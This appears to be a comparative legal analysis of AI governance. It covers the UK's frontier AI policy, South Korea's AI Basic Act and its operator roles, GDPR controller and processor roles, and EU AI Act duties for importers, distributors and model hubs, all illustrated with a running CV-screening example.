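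Narayan's comparison with other countries has weakened since the European Commission's powers over model providers took effect in August, although the Commission doesn't routinely test models before release. The British arrangement may give testers earlier access, but a developer can withdraw when it expects bad results.

Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned in the June debate that a future British government could close the institute overnight. His proposed bill to make it an independent statutory body did not win a place in the ballot for parliamentary time.

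### What happened to the frontier AI bill?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which announced the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise. No bill followed, and in June 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Alexander was still asking when ministers would start a consultation.

The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a bill to let companies test new products in "sandboxes" supervised by regulators, but did not mention an AI bill. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why the government had changed course, the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that AI has many applications and regulators understand their own sectors. According to Hansard, the government believes that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use".

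Ministers sounded more willing to legislate after Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer and gave Narayan a seat in cabinet. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling developers that they should not release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, but no UK law makes this a general duty.

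The government is instead using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

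Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the new clause much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If that is right, the clause could become the UK's first legal power aimed at developers. Developers' duties would still depend largely on the secondary legislation.

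*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. It suggested that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary, along with narrower rules and an international convention.

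Ministers have since given mixed signals. On 30 November, Burnham called on countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

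In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. That still seems accurate, since the government had apparently published neither a frontier AI bill nor a consultation on one by early December.

### Should existing regulators stay in charge?

Lord Markham, a Conservative, thinks a single AI regulator could not cover health, education, defence and the media, but each regulator could manage AI in its own field. Lord Young, also a Conservative, fears that more rules would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. He argues that developers have a commercial incentive to be safe, and cites Anthropic's decision to send its Mythos model to the institute.

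Supporters also value speed and flexibility, because regulators can apply laws they already have. Lord Harper does not want to spend years debating legislation, as he says happened with the Online Safety Act. But he would pass a short law requiring regulators to adopt the principles, and the government has not passed one.

Critics say this approach is inconsistent and leaves gaps. Lord Thomas, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, argues that problems such as bias and poor transparency are the same in every sector and need one set of principles, preferably with one regulator. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who has long campaigned for an AI law, asked what happens where there is no competent regulator. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, told a debate that existing enforcement works where people provide a service, because regulators can audit them, but that there is no equivalent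 for AI tools (Hansard, 2025).

Lord Watson, a Labour peer, thinks regulating use ignores risks that arise during development. He noted that Anthropic chose not to release Mythos to the public, but that a less careful company might have.

There is a strong case for relying on existing regulators to oversee banks, hospitals and employers. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, knows more about lending than a new AI regulator would. But no sector regulator supervises the training of general models, and one company's caution does not show that its competitors will be cautious too. The UK could keep its sector regulators and still pass a separate law for frontier developers.

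### The hiring example in the United Kingdom

Suppose C, a British retailer, uses B's tool and rejects D. Under the Equality Act 2010, C must not discriminate in how it chooses staff. If the tool puts older applicants at a disadvantage, C may have discriminated indirectly even if it did not mean to, unless it can show that the method was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. C can't escape liability by saying that B built the tool.

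D would sue C in an employment tribunal. B could also be liable if it knowingly helped C to discriminate, but that is hard to prove when the bias is accidental. In Colorado, a court would divide the fault between B and C. In the UK, C would probably have to pay the whole award and then try to recover some of it from B under their contract.

C is also normally responsible for D's personal data, because it decides why and how the data are used. If the tool rejects D without meaningful human involvement, C must tell D about the decision and let D contest it and ask for a person to intervene. These safeguards do not apply if a recruiter properly considers the CV, but C must still tell applicants how it uses their data.

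Lord Holmes told the House of Lords that young people were missing out on shortlists without knowing that AI had rejected them. Data protection law already requires some disclosure, so part of the problem may be weak enforcement. A rejected applicant also needs some evidence of discrimination before the organisation that rejected them has to explain its decision.

No AI law requires B to test its tool for bias or give C documents about it, so C must ask for both in the contract. Regulators can still influence B. In 2024, the ICO audited several makers of recruitment tools, with their agreement, and made nearly 300 recommendations. In July 2026, the government began consulting on technology that employers use to monitor workers and make decisions about them. The options range from statutory guidance to regulation. The consultation focuses on people who already have jobs, so applicants like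 D may gain little.

A owes D no duties under these hiring rules. Even if A gave its model to the AI Security Institute before release, testers looking for dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to check how the model ranks a CV showing a thirty-year career.

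## Should a law define one "AI business operator" or several separate roles?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026. It imposes most of its duties on a single group, "AI business operators". Lawmakers named two kinds of operator but mostly did not specify which kind owes which duty. The science ministry has since tried to divide the duties through a decree and guidelines.

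### Operators and users

The two kinds of operator are AI developers, which develop and provide AI, and AI-using business operators, which use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. A company, individual or public body can be either or both.

A user is anyone who receives an AI product or service. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, explains that the Act does not regulate users.

Who has duties under the Act therefore depends on what it means to "provide" AI. The ministry's guidelines treat a hospital, railway or employer that uses AI in its own work as a user. Park explains that the ministry wanted to avoid burdening every industry. As a result, a company that sells diagnostic software must inform and protect the hospital, but the hospital has no duty under the Act to tell its patients about the software.

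Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* interprets the guidelines more broadly and treats firms as operators if they use off-the-shelf AI to provide services, which could include the hospital. But according to Park's summary, the guidelines exclude firms that provide only the results of using AI, which supports the narrower interpretation.

### Which operator owes which duty?

The table shows how the decree and guidelines divide the main duties, based on the accounts by Park and Eichen.

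| Duty | AI developer | AI-using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI | No | Yes |
| Label AI-generated output | No | Yes |
| Manage the risks of high-impact AI | Risks from design, data and training | Risks from use |
| Explain high-impact AI | Document how the system works and what data trained it | Publish and carry out a plan for explaining results to users |
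| Protect users of high-impact AI | Build in safeguards and test them | Test in real conditions and handle complaints |
| Keep high-impact AI under human oversight | Design the controls | Make sure staff can use them |
| Keep records on high-impact AI | Yes | Yes |
| Try to assess high-impact AI's effects on fundamental rights | No | Yes |
| Manage the risks of the largest models | Yes | Only after substantially modifying the model |

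An AI-using operator can give notice in a contract, a manual or the product itself, and doesn't have to give notice where the use of AI is obvious. It can label most content with a hidden mark if it also tells the user once in a visible or audible way. Deepfakes always need a label that people can perceive.

According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the decree lets an AI-using operator rely on the developer's work for high-impact AI if the developer has taken the required measures and the operator has not substantially changed the system's functions. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the rule for giving relief to most businesses that use AI but do not build it. Eichen thinks the relief is narrower, because the operator must still adapt the developer's measures to its own setting and remains responsible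 for oversight and records. If Eichen is right, a firm that only filed the developer's documents would not comply.

The duties for the largest models apply only if training took at least 10^26 operations, the technology is state of the art, and the system could have broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. According to Eichen, the developer must update its list of identified risks every quarter and report safety incidents within 24 hours, compared with 72 hours in New York.

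A firm that modifies such a model may take on these duties itself, for example by retraining a third or more of its parameters (weights). This test can give a different result from the EU's one-third test, which measures computing. Suppose A's model has 500 billion weights and took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. B fine-tunes all the weights on its two million old job applications, which takes 6 × 10^21 operations. B has used 0.005% of the original computing, far below the EU threshold, but has retrained all the weights, well above the Korean one. If B used a method that adjusts only a few weights, it would stay below both thresholds.

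### How much did lawmakers leave to the ministry?

Park quotes a committee chairman who wanted to pass the bill first and amend any unfinished parts later. The ministry then had to decide who counted as an operator, set the computing threshold, and divide the high-impact duties between developers and AI-using operators. Much of this detail is in non-binding guidelines.

At the end of October, 박 (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that the ministry had still not issued two notices on how to carry out the duties, although companies had been subject to the Act for nine months. It had published a draft on high-impact AI in March and one on the largest models in July.

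Commentators also disagree about what happens when a firm changes a system's purpose. Eichen reports that under the guidance, a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer. Park finds no rule in the Act or guidelines for reassigning roles after such a change. CCIA (2025), a technology industry group, had asked the government to treat the firm that repurposes a system, rather than the original developer, as the system's developer. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, made a similar request a year later, so companies evidently do not consider the question settled.

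The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the first could come in late January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, it will investigate only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses, although Eichen notes that it can still order a company to correct a violation. The ministry can also suspend a service, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

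### Japan, Vietnam and Brazil

Japan uses both approaches. Its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, first issued in 2024, distinguish developers of AI systems, providers that build those systems into products and services, and business users that use them in their work. Some principles apply to all three roles and others to only one. Japan's 2025 promotion law instead puts firms that develop, provide or use AI into one broad group, whose members are asked to cooperate with government policy. Park describes the law as relying on guidance rather than penalties, which makes it less necessary to specify each firm's duties.

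Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, separately defines developers, providers, deployers, users and affected people. A developer designs or trains a model or system, a provider markets it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer uses it in professional or commercial work. The EU's definition of "provider" combines the first two sets of activities.

Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338 in December 2024, and Park reported in 2026 that the Chamber of Deputies was still reviewing it. The Senate's version defines three roles: developers, distributors and "appliers", who use a system in their own name or for their own benefit. It calls all three "AI agents", which here means companies and people rather than software.

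| | Builds AI | Supplies it to others | Uses it at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (ministry's reading) | AI developer, if it also provides the AI | AI-using operator | User, with no duties |
| Japan (guidelines) | Developer | Provider | Business user |
| Vietnam | Developer | Provider | Deployer |
| Brazil (Senate's bill) | Developer | Distributor | Applier |

Employer C would have a role with responsibilities in Japan, Vietnam and Brazil, though Japan's are voluntary and Brazil's are not yet law. In South Korea, the ministry gives C protection but no responsibilities.

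### Does a single role leave fewer gaps?

In principle, a single role prevents firms from avoiding a duty by claiming that it belongs to another firm in the supply chain. It also suits a company like Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, because Naver builds its own models and runs services on them, and would gain little from deciding which of its departments was the developer.

But a single role can still leave gaps if its definition is too narrow. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports an example from the lawyer Kang Ji-won. A lender that assesses applicants with AI it built itself could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and is therefore neither kind of operator. It might then have no duty to tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who did not know about the AI could not challenge it. Kang wanted the law to rule out this interpretation, but did not claim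 that the lender is exempt.

The Federation of Korean Industries complained that the Act does not make clear whether a company has an operator's duties for AI that only its own staff use. It asked the government to treat such tools separately unless they are high-impact.

A single role can also give firms duties they are poorly placed to carry out. Park gives the example of a start-up that resells a hiring tool without changing it. In the EU, the start-up would be a distributor with fairly light duties, such as checking for the CE mark. In South Korea, it is an AI-using operator and must try to assess the tool's effects on applicants it will never meet. Developers have a similar problem. The guidelines expect them to train the firms that use their AI, but a developer that publishes its model on a hub may not know who those firms are.

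Putting developers and AI-using operators in the same group also doesn't ensure that they share information. According to the federation, the Act only requires developers to make an effort to supply documents, so AI-using operators struggle to get what they need. The federation wants to make supplying these documents compulsory and, in exchange, end the requirement to publish compliance information online. This would help AI-using operators, but without online publication, outsiders would find it harder to check the work of either group.

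### Can firms choose their own role?

Separate roles can match duties to what each firm controls, but they also give firms a reason to arrange their business to get the lighter duties. Suppose company B builds a hiring tool in Vietnam and a small subsidiary sells it under the subsidiary's name. The subsidiary is then the provider and must manage the tool's risks, even if all the engineers work for B. B is still the developer, but the authorities would have to look beyond the name on the product to find the people who could fix it.

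Korean companies can also influence their role. Under the ministry's reading, a bank that buys a loan-scoring tool is a user, while one that builds the tool and sells it to other banks is a developer. Kang's lender might be neither a user nor a developer. The umbrella term does not stop companies from influencing their role, because it covers only companies that provide AI.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by defining roles by what a firm does, letting one firm hold several roles, and moving duties to whoever changes a system's purpose. The EU does all three to some extent, but this has made its rules long and disputed. Park thinks even a short law should keep the roles distinct and that, when a developer loses control of its system, the duty should pass to whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost.

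Separate roles seem better for most duties. The ministry itself had to divide the high-impact duties between developers and AI-using operators before companies could follow them. But an umbrella term is useful for duties that any firm can perform, such as keeping records or answering a regulator's questions. Brazil's bill has both an umbrella term and separate roles.

### Plans to change the Korean Act

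The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has told the ministry to make "affected persons" the protected group instead of "users", and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Park, who served on the council, supports both changes.

The ministry set up a study group of about 50 people in March. 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, reported that a smaller group had begun turning its ideas into legal text in September and that the ministry planned to pursue reform in the fourth quarter. The drafters may write alternative versions of an article where opinions are sharply divided. On 6 November, the council decided that the government should generally amend the Act and other existing laws before creating new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

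안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills from members of the National Assembly between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Ahn Cheol-soo, would require developers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content and AI-using operators to add visible labels. This resembles the EU's division between providers and deployers.

The media and communications regulator is preparing a separate law to protect people who use AI services. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (서, 2026) reports that, at a debate on 30 November, an internet industry representative warned that service providers might be held responsible for technical features they cannot change. If the new law defines its own roles, companies could have to work out their role under each law separately.

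### The hiring example in South Korea

Suppose B sells its CV tool to C in Seoul, and C lets the tool automatically reject the lower-ranked half of applicants. The tool is probably high-impact AI. B develops and provides the tool, so it has the duties of both a developer and an AI-using operator. B must tell C that the tool runs on high-impact AI and, before supplying it, must try to assess its effects on applicants. Park finds it unclear whether A also has high-impact duties as the developer of the general-purpose model.

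On the ministry's reading, C is a user and so need not tell D about the tool. Park objects that a firm that deploys AI fits the phrase "by use of" AI better than a reseller does. But C could reply that an operator must provide a product or service, and that C provides D with neither when it rejects D's application. That argument would be harder for a bank that lends money or a hospital that treats patients. So C might remain a user even if a court decided that banks and hospitals were operators.

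Having a recruiter make the final decision would usually keep the tool out of the high-impact category, but Eichen's account suggests it might not if the recruiter simply approves the ranking. B could still have transparency duties if the tool counts as generative AI. The Federation of Korean Industries fears that the Act's definition is broad enough to include tools that only produce scores.

Now suppose C builds the tool itself on A's model and uses it only for its own hiring. C has developed AI but provided it to nobody, so, like Kang's lender, it could argue that it is not an operator. If C shares the tool with a sister company, it may become a developer, because the sister company is a separate legal entity that receives AI from C. C might then have to protect the sister company as a user but still not have to notify D.

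## Can data protection's controller and processor roles serve as a model for AI?

Data protection's roles can serve only in part as a model for AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, assigns roles according to who makes the decisions, and companies cannot contract out of them. AI laws could usefully copy that rule. But the GDPR gives most duties to the customer and treats the supplier as its subordinate, which poorly describes a small firm's relationship with the company that trained the model it uses.

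### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A controller determines the purposes and means of processing the data, or roughly why and how the data is processed. Parties that determine these together are joint controllers. A processor is a separate party that handles the data on a controller's behalf.

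The controller must follow the GDPR's principles and be able to prove it. The processor must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure, keep records and tell the controller about any breach. The two must have a written contract, and regulators can fine either of them.

The main guide to these roles is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. Under the guidelines, only the controller can decide which data to use, whose data to use, how long to keep them and who can see them, which are together called the "essential means". A processor can choose practical details such as software and specific security measures.

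Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on the facts. Suppose a shop hires a marketing firm as its processor, and the firm also uses the shop's customer list to develop its own business. The firm becomes a controller for that extra use, even if the contract calls it a processor, and breaks the law by going beyond the shop's instructions. A company that stores its customers' data with a large cloud provider is still the controller, even if it could not negotiate the provider's standard terms.

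A firm can have different roles for different operations. The marketing firm remains a processor when it sends out the shop's advertisements.

### How the AI Act's test differs

Under the AI Act, a firm's role depends mainly on whether it markets a system under its own name or uses one in its work. An outsider can often check this by looking at the product. The GDPR's test is harder to apply because it may take an investigation to work out who decided the purposes and means of processing. It is also harder to manipulate, because changing the name on the product does not change who made those decisions.

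The two laws also apply in different circumstances. The GDPR applies as soon as a developer collects personal data for training, whether or not it markets the model. But it doesn't apply to a system that handles no personal data, however dangerous, such as one that only controls factory machinery. A general AI law therefore couldn't rely on the GDPR's roles alone.

### Training a model, offering it and using it

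The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) divides a model's life into development, which includes collecting data and training, and deployment, which covers everything afterwards. The Irish regulator requested the opinion because national regulators had no common position. The EDPB told regulators to examine each case and did not assign a fixed role to developers or their customers.

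In the hiring example, developer A is normally the controller for the personal data it trains on, because it decides what to collect and why. If firm B fine-tunes the model on old job applications to improve its own product, B is a controller too. If employer C instead tells B to fine-tune a version on C's records for C's use alone, B is probably C's processor.

When A offers its model through a programming interface, B's tool sends CVs to A and receives rankings. A is a processor if it handles the CVs only to provide this service. If A also keeps them to train its next model, it is a controller for that use. C is the controller for screening its applicants, because it decided to screen them and chose the tool.

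The model itself may also contain personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get that data. A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice could not pass this test.

If A trained its model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects a different controller that deploys the model, such as C, to have appropriately checked how A developed it. C should consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. C should check more thoroughly if its use creates greater risks for the people in the training data. Under the AI Act, B must declare that its tool complies with data protection law, but the EDPB warns that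 this declaration is not conclusive.

If the model is anonymous, A's earlier violation should not make C's use of it unlawful, though C must still handle the CVs lawfully. But regulators can punish A whether or not the model is anonymous, and in serious cases can order A to erase it. B and C could then lose a tool they depend on because of something A did before they were involved.

### How the EU's top court widened joint control

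Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, had a Facebook fan page and received anonymised visitor statistics. Facebook collected the underlying data with cookies. A German regulator found that neither company had told visitors about the data collection and ordered Wirtschaftsakademie to deactivate the page. Wirtschaftsakademie argued that the regulator should have acted against Facebook instead.

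The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed. According to the CJEU's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), Wirtschaftsakademie was a joint controller because it helped determine the processing by setting parameters such as its target audience. Facebook's terms were non-negotiable, but using someone else's platform did not exempt Wirtschaftsakademie from its own obligations. The court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but the EDPB considers the judgment still valid because the definition of "controller" has not changed in substance.

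In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website to make its goods more visible on the social network. As the EDPB explains, the court held that the retailer was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for earlier or later operations whose purposes and means it did not determine. By the same reasoning, C would not become a controller for A's original training just by using A's model.

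*Russmedia* (2025) extended a platform's responsibility to data its users upload. In 2018, someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, the marketplace's owner, removed it about an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, according to Mondaq's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*. A Romanian appeal court cleared the company because it was only a host, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*.

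The CJEU held that the marketplace's operator was responsible for the personal data in its users' advertisements. The CJEU's *Data protection* (2025) explains that the operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless another GDPR exception applies, according to PwC's *ECJ*. The operator also cannot rely on the liability exemption that EU e-commerce law gives to hosts.

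Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the judgment as making marketplaces controllers, possibly jointly with others, when they process users' content for their own commercial purposes. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* questions whether small firms and sites with many advertisements can realistically carry out the checks. The judgment did not concern AI, but similar reasoning might apply to a website that publishes its users' AI-generated images of real people. If B ran a job site that published CVs, it might have to check any that mentioned a disability or trade union membership.

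### The hiring example under both laws

Suppose A and B both market their products in the EU and the AI Act's high-risk rules are in force.

| What the party does | Likely GDPR role | AI Act role |
|---|---|---|
| A trains its model on personal data | Controller | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| A runs the model on CVs that B sends | Processor | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| A keeps those CVs to train its next model | Controller | Provider of a general-purpose model |
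| B ranks C's applicants on B's servers | Processor | Provider of a high-risk system |
| B combines C's CVs with its own database of candidates | Joint controller with C for the matching | Provider of a high-risk system |
| B sells software that C runs on its own computers | Probably none for the screening | Provider of a high-risk system |
| C screens applicants with the tool | Controller | Deployer |

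The row on B's database follows an example from the EDPB. A recruitment company looks for candidates both in its own database and among CVs that an employer has received. The company and the employer are joint controllers for the matching, but the company alone controls its database and the employer alone controls the later hiring process.

B's position differs most between the two laws. B has the most duties in the chain under the AI Act, but under the GDPR it may have only a processor's duties, or none if it never handles an applicant's data.

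Applicant D would normally take a data protection complaint to C. If B is only a processor, it must help C respond to D's requests. If B and C are joint controllers, D can exercise the same rights against either company, however they have divided the work.

### Who is really in charge?

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the GDPR's roles don't match the balance of power in AI supply chains. The customer is usually the controller, and the supplier usually claims to be a processor that follows the customer's instructions. But the supplier designs and runs the model, typically writes the contract, and can change or withdraw the service. The customer may be a small company that has no AI expertise and can't inspect the model. For example, an employer can tell its recruitment service provider to delete an applicant's CV after six months, but it can't tell the model's developer how the model should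 treat a gap in employment.

According to Cobbe and colleagues, suppliers also call themselves processors when they use customers' data for their own purposes. A court would judge their role by what they do with the data rather than by what the contract calls them, but only after someone had sued or a regulator had investigated.

The EDPB's distinction between essential and non-essential means makes sense for protecting data, but it could let a processor make the decision that may matter most to D. If choosing a model counts as choosing software, B could replace A's model with a cheaper one and remain a processor, even if the switch changed every applicant's ranking.

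Joint control might correct the imbalance. Several organisations can be controllers for the same operation, and the EDPB stresses that they need not be equally responsible. Regulators could therefore hold A responsible for its part without excusing C. This partly answers the concern in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, that often no single organisation can legitimately be held accountable.

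But joint control doesn't cover every powerful supplier. The EDPB says that a company with no purpose of its own, which is merely paid for its services, is a processor. A could therefore become a controller by learning from D's CV, but probably not just because its model determines D's ranking. *Wirtschaftsakademie* did not solve this problem, because nobody disputed that Facebook was a controller and the judgment extended responsibility to the weaker party.

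Joint controllers must also agree on who does what. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that this can work when companies don't know about each other. They describe an "accountability horizon": a company can usually identify the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further away, but not the rest. C knows B and may have heard of A, but probably doesn't know who labelled A's training data. AI agents that pass personal data between several firms' tools could make the chain even harder to follow.

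Contracts are another way to correct the imbalance. A controller may use only processors that provide sufficient guarantees, and must recheck those guarantees from time to time, with audits where appropriate. The EDPB suggests that officially approved standard clauses can help customers with little bargaining power. A large bank could probably negotiate audits and advance notice of model updates, while a small retailer might have nobody who could carry out an audit even if its contract allowed one.

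*Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how much influence technology suppliers have over processing when power is clearly unequal. Under the final guidelines, weak bargaining power does not justify accepting unlawful terms, and a controller that freely accepts a supplier's terms takes full responsibility for them. This protects D, because C cannot excuse itself by blaming B. But if every supplier offers similar terms, C's only alternative may be to screen applicants without AI.

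Cobbe and colleagues similarly criticised the draft AI Act because the original developer would have had no obligations once a customer changed a system's purpose. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the original developer to help the new provider and by placing separate duties on model providers. A's duties as a model provider do not depend on instructions from C, so on this point the AI Act suits the supply chain better than the GDPR does.

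Legislators could keep such direct duties on suppliers and add the GDPR's rule that a company's actual role outweighs its label. Regulators could also then treat B as a provider if it sold its tool through a subsidiary, as in the Vietnamese example. Establishing the facts would take time, so it seems sensible to keep the simpler marketing test for ordinary cases and use the factual test when a company appears to be avoiding its duties.

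## What duties fall on importers, distributors, cloud hosts and model hubs?

Some firms in an AI supply chain only import, resell or host a system, or rent out the computers it runs on. The EU gives importers and distributors duties taken from product-safety law, but these duties fit downloads and remote services badly. China and California have written rules for some online platforms. The United States proposed requiring cloud hosts to check their customers but seems to have dropped the proposal.

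### Importers and distributors

Under the AI Act, an importer is a person or firm in the EU that first puts on the EU market an AI system bearing the name or trademark of someone based outside the EU. A distributor is any firm in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes the system available in the EU. Suppose B, the maker of the CV tool, is in Toronto. A Dublin company that brings the tool to the EU market under B's name is the importer, and a Madrid reseller that buys it from the Dublin company is a distributor. If either company sold the tool under its own name, it could become the provider under Article 25(1).

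Both roles carry duties only for high-risk systems. Before the first sale, the Dublin company must check that B has completed the conformity assessment, written the technical documentation, attached the CE mark and appointed a representative in the EU. Steptoe's *Obligations for Importers / Distributors / Authorized Representatives of High-risk AI systems* (2024) explains that the company must also add its own name and address. If it has sufficient reason to think that the tool doesn't comply or that the papers are fake, it can't sell the tool until B fixes the problem.

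The Madrid reseller has fewer duties under *Article 24* of the EU AI Act. It must check for the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions, and confirm that B and the importer have met certain duties of their own, such as putting their names on the product. If the information it holds gives it reason to think the tool breaks the requirements, the reseller must stop selling it and must fix, withdraw or recall those already sold, or make sure that B or the importer does. If the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the reseller must also alert the authorities immediately.

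Neither company has to test how the tool ranks older applicants. But if three employers complained to the Madrid reseller that the tool marked down everyone over 50, the reseller would have reason to doubt that the tool complied and could not keep selling it. For hiring tools, these duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

### Authorised representatives

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU if it supplies high-risk systems (Article 22) or general-purpose models (Article 54). The representative works under a written mandate and must verify that the provider has prepared the required documents, keep copies for ten years and give them to the authorities on request. For general-purpose models, it must also verify that the provider has met its other duties. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it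 must end the mandate and tell the authorities why. Slaughter and May point out that the role involves more than receiving mail and brings costs and liability.

Ending the mandate is a strange remedy because, although it alerts the regulator, it also removes the one party in the EU that was holding the provider's documents. If a foreign provider then ignored the regulator, the regulator would have to reach it through its customers.

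The open-source exemption also means that developers of openly licensed models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties. This later deadline applies to many of the models now on hubs.

### Why these roles suit boxed goods

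Importers and distributors have these duties because the AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for product safety, as a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya explains. The scheme suits a medical scanner that contains AI, because the scanner passes through a few known firms, any of which can hold back a shipment. Article 24 requires distributors to ensure that storage and transport don't make a system non-compliant.

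Software sold over the internet often reaches customers without an importer or distributor. If B sells its tool to employer C directly from a website in Toronto, there is no importer, because B itself places the tool on the EU market, and there is no distributor. Only B's representative and C are in the EU. The checks an importer or distributor would have made don't happen unless C makes them.

Updates also make online tools harder for resellers to check than physical products. A distributor can inspect the boxed scanners it sells, but after a reseller of B's online tool checks the papers in March, B may change the ranking model in April without sending the reseller anything. B can withdraw a remote service more easily than it could collect scanners, by switching it off for every customer in a minute, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

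### Is a model hub a provider, a distributor or only a host?

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the developer of a general-purpose model keeps its duties when it releases the model through another company's platform (European Commission, 2025). If A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another company runs, A is the provider. The upload counts as placing the model on the market if it makes the model available in the EU for the first time. The same applies to a first release through a cloud service, or through an app store as part of an app.

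A hub can still become a provider through its own projects. Under the guidelines, the coordinator is usually the provider when a group of organisations develops a model together. Hugging Face played a large part in organising BLOOM, an open language model that many researchers built together. A hub that coordinated a similar project today might well be the model's provider.

Under the guidelines, if developer A first supplies its model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but company B builds it into a product for the EU market anyway, B becomes the model's provider. B would then have to provide documentation for a model it didn't train. The company hosting the model file still has no obligations as a provider.

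A hub is also not the distributor of a model, because the Act defines distributors as firms that supply AI systems, and models are a separate category. A hub that carries a finished system is a harder case. Hugging Face, for example, lets users publish working applications on its site and charges by the hour for the hardware. If B published its CV tool this way, the hub would arguably be making a high-risk system available in the EU. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, accept that hubs might count as distributors, but warn that this would conflict directly with the law that protects hosts from liability for what their users upload.

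That law is now the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. A host is not liable for illegal material it stores for users if it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it finds out. Governments can't require a host to monitor everything it stores. The AI Act expressly leaves these liability rules in place, so a court would probably be reluctant to make a hub check every upload for a CE mark.

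In practice, a hub probably has a weaker version of the distributor's duty, because it can wait for a complaint, while a distributor must check a product before selling it. The DSA's definition of illegal content is broad enough to include the supply of products that break EU law. In 2028, for example, someone might tell the hub that B's tool has no CE mark, or that another upload is a tool for making nude images of real people, which the AI Act now bans. If the notice is convincing and the hub leaves the tool online, it risks losing its protection.

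The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, a site for sharing software that also hosts models, reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably much smaller. Counting users works less well for hubs than for social media, where the people at risk are on the site. One developer can download a model from a hub and use it on millions of people who have never visited the hub.

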